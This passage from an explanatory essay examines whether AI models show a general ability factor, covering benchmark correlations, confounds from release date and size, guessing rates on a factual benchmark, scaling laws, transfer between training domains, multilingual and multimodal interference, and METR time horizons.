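The fall from 92 to 80 percent is only slightly better evidence. With eight models, a correlation of .90 between two tests has a 95 percent confidence interval of about .53 to .98. The earlier period also lasted thirteen months, compared with six for the later one. Krakauer argues that there's almost no time trend within a period, but scores on the competition mathematics test were rising by 34 points a year, so the longer period included more of the general improvement. Average scores on his five tests also rose from 59 to 80 percent, which left the better models less room to differ. The general factor may well have weakened in 2024, but we would expect much the same data if it hadn't.

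He emphasizes another change more, which he calls a "Great Rotation". When he added the model DeepSeek V3, the direction of the general factor turned by 6.4 degrees. He thinks this happened because tools had begun to take over routine procedures. But the factor's weights before and after are still nearly identical, with a similarity of .99, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the factor by 5.6 degrees, so that one model accounts for much of the change.

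### Are there tradeoffs beneath the general factor?

Krakauer's most interesting claim for forecasting the effects of scaling is that the general factor hides tradeoffs. He removed the first component from the five test scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −.24. He concluded that, without the general factor, "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another".

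The subtraction produces nearly all of that average by itself. Because the weights are almost equal, removing the first component is practically the same as subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. Call the remainders *e*₁ to *e*₅, and suppose that each has variance *v* and each pair has covariance *c* on average. Then

*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + *e*₄ + *e*₅ = 0

0 = 5*v* + 20*c*, so *c*/*v* = −1/4

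The second line holds because the five remainders always sum to zero, so their sum has no variance. The variance of the sum equals the five variances plus the twenty covariances (each of the ten pairs counts twice), so the covariances must cancel the variances. The average correlation between the remainders is therefore about −.25, whatever the models are like. It isn't exactly −.25 in real data because the five variances differ a little.

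Suppose each model's five test scores are its general ability plus unrelated luck on each test. These scores contain no tradeoffs, yet after the subtraction every pair of tests correlates −.25. With four tests, the correlation would be −.33.

Krakauer also points out that on the four-test version, four of the six pairs had the same sign in both middle periods. This too could be chance, because if the subtraction makes about three quarters of the pairs negative in each period, nearly four of the six will match on average.

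The subtraction determines the average correlation but not how individual correlations vary around it. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated +.59, and school arithmetic and programming +.53, while arithmetic and science correlated −.80. These look like the narrower factors found in human tests. They show models' *relative* strengths. If a model goes from 60 on both arithmetic and science to 90 on arithmetic and 70 on science, it has improved at both, but its science score has gone from equal to its average to ten points below it.

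Krakauer's own data contain a better test. When he removed only the effect of release date, arithmetic and science, the pair with the strongest apparent tradeoff, correlated +.47. Models that scored higher than expected for their release date in one usually did so in the other.

Real evidence of a tradeoff would come from an experiment in which a developer improved one ability in a model and the raw score for another fell. A comparison between models could suggest a tradeoff if, among models of the same age, size and training budget, those that were better at one task were worse at another, without first subtracting an average of the same scores.

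Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, come closer to this. They analysed more than 4,000 openly available models on six tests, controlling for model size and submitter. Models labelled as tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to instruction following. They scored 1.03 lower on the factor specific to "soft reasoning", which is looser than mathematical reasoning, and 0.22 lower on the general factor. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size raised the general factor by 1.05.

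Since the general factor was lower too, soft reasoning seems to have been worse in absolute terms. Hardy and colleagues present this as a possible tradeoff. But the estimate for soft reasoning was much less stable than the one for instruction following, and another, overlapping label for chat models had estimates of the opposite sign for both, so the possible tradeoff is worth testing with an experiment.

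### What makes the correlations so high

Among people aged 4 to 18, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Most studies of AI models mix systems released years apart, which is similar to mixing children of different ages.

The effect can be large. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47 percent of the variance in arithmetic scores and 72 percent in science scores. Even if the two tests had nothing else in common, this shared trend would make them correlate .58. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark that covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

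Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variance in the general factor. Adjusting for it reduced the first factor's share of the common variance (the variance that tests share) from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, with a margin of error running from a 5-point increase to a 33-point fall. Zhu also points out that the adjustment removes real progress, since newer models have better data and methods. The adjusted figure therefore isn't the true strength of the general factor either.

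Size is easier to interpret. According to Zhu, the general factor in the study of 591 models correlated about .6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Size therefore accounts for about 36 percent of the variance in the general factor, whereas brain size accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in human intelligence. When Kearns removed the expected effect of size from each score, the average correlation between tests fell from .64 to .48. Size may therefore be part of a common cause, but even if every model were equally large, the tests would still correlate more strongly than human tests do.

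The results also depend on which models are included. Many entries on public leaderboards are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Hardy and colleagues warn that counting them as independent makes results look too precise and tilts them towards the largest families. 4,000 entries might contain only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. Duplicates don't always strengthen the general factor, though. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, the first factor's share rose to 90 percent.

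Tests that are too hard or too easy can distort the correlations in either direction. Suppose all the models from 2020 score about 25 percent on two multiple-choice tests, which is what guessing would give, and all the models from 2026 score about 95 percent. Scores on the two tests will correlate almost perfectly across the whole sample, but may hardly correlate among the 2026 models alone.

Developers also build the models in similar ways. Krakauer notes that developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text, and that labs work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Most models use variants of one network design, the transformer. These shared factors can produce correlations if some models get more of them than others, which can happen when some labs have more text and computing power.

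Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one separately because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would be similar under both explanations.

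In the contingent world, a model's abilities are correlated in the way that large houses and expensive cars are correlated among families. The common cause is the company's budget, not a property of the model's mind. None of the three explanations covers this case, and a correlation of this kind would give no reason to expect that improving one ability would improve others. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view but doesn't regard the evidence as strong.

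### Abilities that don't follow the general factor

Some of that evidence comes from Epoch AI's second component, which was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

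The mixture of strengths and weaknesses is expected, because when the first component has only positive weights, every later one must have some negative weights. Krakauer's remainders had to correlate negatively for much the same reason. But the arithmetic doesn't require the models at one end to come from the same company.

A clearer exception is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. To measure this, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. The firm reports accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, and what it calls the hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining.

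In tests from October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured these rates for four leading models.

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

All four are among the world's most capable models, yet one guesses about fifteen times as often as another. Two models from the same company are much closer to each other than to the rest.

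Earlier results also show that knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the first leader, in November 2025, ranked first mainly because of its accuracy, while guessing rates remained high. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57 percent, but Grok 4.20 guessed least, at 17 percent. By September, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 67 percent. MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest guessing rate, 1 percent, meaning that it almost always declined to answer when it didn't have the right answer.

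A combined score can hide this. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Suppose one model gets 60 questions in 100 right and guesses on 59 percent of the others, which gives it about 24 wrong answers and a score of 36. Another gets only 50 right but guesses on 4 percent of the others, so it has 2 wrong answers and scores 48, higher than the first model despite knowing less. Zhu's analysis used this combined score, which followed the main factor fairly well. That is possible because accuracy is part of the score.

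Guessing is partly a habit that a developer can change by rewarding different behaviour. But knowing when you don't know is also an ability, and it's useful in nearly every job. A forecast that abilities will rise together would be much less reassuring if it left this one out.

Picture puzzles may be another exception. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, which load very highly on the general factor in people, and the scores correlated only .09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.57 to .68, so the scores may still correlate somewhat with the general factor. But the models generally did better on a text version of the puzzles, while the people in the study found that version harder, so the same puzzles evidently make different demands on models and people.

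Creativity is only a partial exception. In the study by Beaty and colleagues, models' overall creativity scores correlated .55 with reasoning on unfamiliar letter puzzles and .62 with general knowledge. These correlations are high by human standards but lower than those among the creative areas themselves, which averaged about .78.

### Why all three explanations fit

In the *common-cause explanation*, size is an obvious candidate for the shared cause, as are the amount and quality of training. If such a property helped about equally on all five tests, we would expect the nearly equal loadings in Krakauer's data. Guessing rates also fit this view, because a guessing habit that developers set separately would belong to the specific part of the score.

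The *sampling explanation* fits because most benchmarks for language models consist of written questions with written answers. Whether the subject is law or algebra, a model has to read the question, keep track of its conditions and produce an answer in the right form. By Thomson's formula, an average correlation of .73 means that a typical test uses about 73 percent of the bonds, compared with about two fifths for people. That share is very large, but models also differ in how many bonds they have, which would raise the correlations further. The explanation also fits the picture puzzles, which presumably use fewer of the processes that text requires.

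*Mutualism* could explain the correlation if, for example, practice with code helps a model learn logic. If mutual help caused all of the correlation, a value of .73 across 16 equally interacting abilities would put the largest eigenvalue at about 0.84, compared with 0.70 for people. Unlimited growth begins at 1, so AI models might be closer to it than people are. But some of the correlation may have other causes. At .48, the average Kearns found after allowing for model size, the eigenvalue falls to 0.74, and allowing for company budgets and shared training data could lower it much further.

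A real fall in the correlations during 2024 wouldn't help us choose between the explanations either. If abilities share a common cause, the correlations would fall when developers began to work on the parts specific to each ability. If tests sample bonds, the correlations would fall when developers added bonds that only one ability uses. Under mutualism, they would fall if abilities helped each other less with newer training methods. Under process overlap theory, they would fall if models had outgrown a shared bottleneck, as the most able people do according to the theory.

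The samples also leave out the systems that would count most strongly against joint growth. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. It couldn't take a vocabulary or arithmetic test, so it isn't in any of these tables, and the correlations describe only systems built to be good at many things.

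## 2023 to 2026: what scaling and training do to one model's abilities

AI developers train families of language models that share a design and a training method but differ in size. This is close to giving a person a brain ten times larger and testing them again, which nobody can do. Developers can also train an existing model on one subject, or add a language or a medium, and see what happens to its other abilities. So there are experiments on all three ways of scaling.

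### More compute for everything

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and truthfulness. One component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance, and three accounted for about 97 percent. Within each family, the first component closely followed this equation:

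*ability* = *θ* × log(*compute*) + *ν*

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore added about the same amount of ability. The values of *θ* and *ν* differed between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The other two components, which emphasised reasoning and programming, generally rose in straight lines too, at their own rates. The pattern was so regular that Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

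Test scores can hide this kind of divergence. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to a model's log-odds of answering a mathematics question correctly, and 1 to its log-odds on a history question. If the model starts at 50 percent on both (log-odds of 0), three tenfold increases take it to 99.8 percent in mathematics and 95 percent in history. The scores are less than five points apart, but the model makes about 19 times as many mistakes in history as in mathematics. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to avoid this ceiling on scores by rating how demanding each question is, on scales with no upper limit.

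Larger models also do better across languages. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) gave models the same mathematical problems in 15 languages. Model size was the strongest predictor of success, with a coefficient of 1.77, compared with 0.77 for how much data a language has. The analysis explained 92 percent of the differences between languages, but only 23 percent of the differences in which languages suited which models. Each model still had its own pattern of stronger and weaker languages.

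### Does compute act as a common cause?

Within a model family, compute looks very much like a common cause, because many scores rise when a developer increases it. But compute can raise an ability only if the training data exercises that ability. More compute would not have taught AlphaGo any vocabulary, for example, because it had no text to learn from.

It's harder to tell how much of the general factor across models comes from scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance, and model size accounted for 47 percent of that factor's variance. Kearns thinks the factor is mostly a stand-in for size and instead proposes a "structured capabilities" statistical model, in which size influences several capabilities and those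 capabilities influence the test scores, with some error at each step.

Three main capabilities emerged. The first covers simple operations such as counting objects and reading dates, and it improves even in fairly small models. The second covers logical deduction and recognising sarcasm, and it improves at larger sizes. The third covers tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them, and only the largest models have much of it. The three accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance respectively, so no single one dominated.

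This doesn't show that size was behind the general factor. Kearns changed the ordinary analysis in two ways, by adding size and by replacing the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve. A version with the curve but without size split the variance almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the curve probably broke up the general factor. All three capabilities also still rose with size, which by itself would make them correlate at about .40 to .48.

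Size is not the whole cause either. Kearns withheld one task at a time, then used the lower-scoring 80 percent of models to predict how the rest would do on it. The average squared error was 3.56 for predictions from size alone, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method, and 1.16 for the structured capabilities. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. Models of the same size evidently differ in ways that matter across many tasks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by giving each model family its own variables for design and training.

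### Many small skills

Compute could also raise many abilities together even if a model contained no general ability. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that for some kinds of prediction, a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first.

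Suppose each prediction needs one skill, and the *k*th most common skill is needed in proportion to 1/*k*². Once a model has learned the *n* most common skills, the share of predictions that need a missing one is about 0.6/*n*. That is 6 percent after 10 skills, 0.6 percent after 100 and 0.06 percent after 1,000. The model learns each skill suddenly, but its average error falls smoothly because the decline is the sum of many small drops.

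These skills resemble Thomson's bonds, except that bonds vary independently from person to person, while models trained on similar text should learn their skills in a similar order. A model that has the 1,000th skill will have nearly all of the 999 before it. Two tests can then correlate strongly across models even if they share no skills, because both scores depend on how many skills each model has learned.

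How smoothly abilities seem to improve, and how much they seem to improve together, depends on where a test's skills are on the list. In this invented example, the exam gives the same number of marks to each tenfold stretch of the list, up to 100,000.

| Test | 100 skills learned | 1,000 learned | 10,000 learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, which uses skills 1 to 500 equally | 20% | 100% | 100% |
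| A broad exam | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| A trick that needs only skill 3,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A task whose skills never occur in the data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The broad exam improves steadily. Grammar stops improving early, the trick appears all at once, and the last task never improves however large the model becomes. A developer can also change the order in which a model learns skills by adding data. If half the training text were about chess, the model would learn chess skills before skills that are common elsewhere.

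Ruan and colleagues mention a theory by Arora and Goyal that derives performance on complex skills from combinations of basic ones. If a model has an 80 percent chance of applying any basic skill correctly, it will succeed 80 percent of the time on a task that needs one skill but only 1 percent of the time on a task that needs twenty. If the chance rises to 98 percent, its success rate on the twenty-skill task rises to 67 percent. This can look like a new ability even though the basic skills have only become more reliable.

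Some evidence suggests that models learn discrete skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research that measured a language model's error separately for different groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. It also cites evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. But Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that language models mostly improve gradually, and that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation than a vast number of hidden jumps.

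The theories also differ on how far rare skills lag behind common ones. In the quantization model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it comes up, so in the 1/*k*² example the 1,000th skill takes a hundred times as long as the 100th. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this model usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training. It proposes the Domino model instead, in which skills are learned one after another and the 1,000th takes only ten times as long as the 100th. The Domino model seems to fit published results better, and it would mean that more training improves neglected abilities sooner than the quantization model predicts.

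### Training on one subject

Developers can train a model on one subject in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning on a small, 4-billion-parameter model. They trained each copy of the model on 5,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles), then tested it on all four. These are the gains in percentage points.

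| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every number is positive, so at first sight they look like direct measurements of the mutualism model's interaction matrix. For each point gained in the trained subject, the other subjects gained 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.17 in the 2006 example with 16 abilities. If four abilities all helped one another equally, a gain of 0.35 would mean entries of about 0.21 in **M** and a largest eigenvalue of 0.62, well below the value of 1 at which growth would continue without limit.

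The real figure is probably lower. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing should give 25 percent. The untrained model scored about 10 percent, and training on mathematics raised that to 20 percent, still below chance. Much of the gain in science probably came from learning to finish an answer in the required form. Mathematics also improved by about 20 points whatever the model practised, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the training mostly brought out mathematics the model had already learned from text.

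The help also largely disappeared once a model had received such training. The researchers trained copies on two subjects in a row and compared each result with training on one subject alone. Of the 24 differences, 16 were negative. Training on mathematics after science cut the science score from 38.3 to 25.4 percent, but training on mathematics before science raised it to 40.8 percent. The effect of mathematics on science thus changed sign with the order of training, whereas each entry of **M** in the mutualism equation is a fixed number.

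Most of this harm was avoidable. Training the model on mathematics, science and logic one after another, in the worst order, gave scores of 78, 27 and 64 percent respectively. Training it on all three mixed together gave 80, 40 and 95 percent. Separate models, each trained on one subject, scored 83, 38 and 88 percent in their own subjects. So the large drops came from the training schedule, and a 4-billion-parameter model had enough capacity for all three subjects.

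*CARE-RL* (2026) found small losses in a model of the same size that had already received more training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's mathematics average by 8.2 points and lowered its averages for chat and for following instructions by about 1 point each, or roughly 0.12 points for each point gained in mathematics. Training on chat lowered the mathematics average by 1.9 points but raised the average for following instructions by 2.0.

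The method of training can matter more than the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics with each of two methods, using the same problems for both.

| Average score | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
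| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Training on mathematics with reinforcement learning raised scores on everything else too. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 22 points but lowered scores on tasks that need little reasoning by 25. Programming, one of the other reasoning tasks, rose from 29.7 to 40.6 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.9 with fine-tuning. The tradeoff under fine-tuning appears in the raw scores, so it is not an artifact of subtracting a general factor.

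These losses may reflect changed behaviour more than lost ability, though. On one test, which asks a model whether a statement is made up, the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 percent. Both scores are below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and a model that gets nearly every such question wrong has probably stopped giving its answers in the expected form. Huan and colleagues explain the losses by showing that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representations more than reinforcement learning does. In mathematics the average shift was indeed larger, at 19.2 compared with 8.5, but on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, the shifts were almost equal, at 38.2 and 36.9.

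### Adding languages and media

A model that learns Swahili as well as English gains new parts, but both languages have to fit into the same parameters. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments to see how languages affect one another. They trained models on equal amounts of two languages and measured how much text the models needed to match a model trained on only one of them. If a model needed exactly twice as much, the second language had made no difference, and they scored this as 0. Positive scores meant that the second language helped, and negative scores meant that it interfered.

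Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so most languages interfered with each other. How much one language helped another was nearly unrelated to how much the second helped the first (correlation −.11). The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, so individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern.

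Interference shrinks as models grow. Longpre and colleagues estimate that serving four times as many languages equally well requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs about a third less text than before, so training on the others helps the model learn it, though the languages also compete for the model's capacity. Training the larger model takes 3.8 times as much compute, compared with 4 times for four separate models, so the need for a larger model almost offsets the saving in text.

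In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) fitted curves to models trained on pairs of media, such as speech and text. The curves predicted a "competition barrier", a scale below which a joint model does worse than two separate ones and above which training on each medium improves performance on the other.

That prediction comes largely from the form of the equation. As *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, the 2023 equation treats help as a constant and sets it against competition terms that depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. If help is 0.05 and competition starts at 0.20 and halves with each tenfold increase in size, the two are equal after two such increases, and help is larger after that. Any positive constant for help must eventually exceed competition.

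*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached a less hopeful result after 268 experiments with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. The table shows how each medium affected the learning of the others. Negative numbers indicate interference.

| Medium added | Effect on text | Effect on images | Effect on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
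| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Audio | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |

If images made up half the training data, a coefficient of −0.56 would mean that the model learned from its text as though there were 24 percent less text. The two positive figures varied too much between analyses to count as evidence that one medium helped the model learn another. Media also competed for parameters. When audio was only a tenth of the data, the model learned it as if the model were about a fifth of its actual size.

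These coefficients measure how efficiently a model learns, so they aren't entries of **M**, but their signs mean the same thing. The signs can change, though, depending on what we count as an ability. When Khandelwal and colleagues treated understanding and generating images as separate tasks, text helped the model learn to understand images (+0.40) but hindered it in learning to generate them (−0.72).

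In the 2026 equation, each coefficient keeps its sign at every scale, so interference fades towards zero as models and data grow but never turns into help. The equation therefore can't produce a competition barrier like the one in the 2023 study. In both studies, the form of the equation largely determined the predictions for very large models. The 2026 equation predicted most results within 2.6 percent in three further runs, including one with 12.6 billion parameters. That model is still small by commercial standards, and the researchers leave much larger ones to future work.

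### Uneven growth by late 2026

Developers of commercial models use all of these methods at once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the results with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the best models of the time across several domains.

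| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving a car (Tesla's system) | measured differently | about 20 months |

Operating a computer was far behind mathematics, but it was improving about as fast. At equal rates, the weaker ability reaches any given level a fixed time after the stronger one, here about two years. Driving was improving more slowly. If one ability doubled every 3 months and another every 20, after five years the first would have grown about a millionfold and the second eightfold. Both would have improved the whole time, as abilities had in every domain that METR examined.

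The estimates are noisy, and the choice of domains probably makes AI look more capable than it is. Benchmarks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train for. METR points out that the main skills of managers and nurses hardly appear in them. In its later explainer, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls AI capabilities "jagged" and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

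The leading abilities were still growing quickly in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that take people far longer than those in its original set, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

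Models were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article connects this weakness to reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

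These levels are very uneven, but neither result shows judgement getting worse as coding improved. In the fine-tuning experiment, performance on the simpler tasks did get worse. An ability can fall behind another without getting worse, although a user who needs both for one job may not notice the difference.

Some of the joint growth may come from models making fewer mistakes at each step, which would help with long tasks in any domain, much as better attention helps with many kinds of tasks in process overlap theory. METR suggests that long tasks may be harder for AI models because they have more steps at which to fail. But making fewer mistakes would help little with a task that a model fails for another reason, such as not knowing which tests would be useful.

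Time horizons also become less informative further above human level, because a task that no person can do has no human completion time to record. The measure can show how far a model's judgement is behind people's, but not how far its mathematics or coding has gone beyond theirs.
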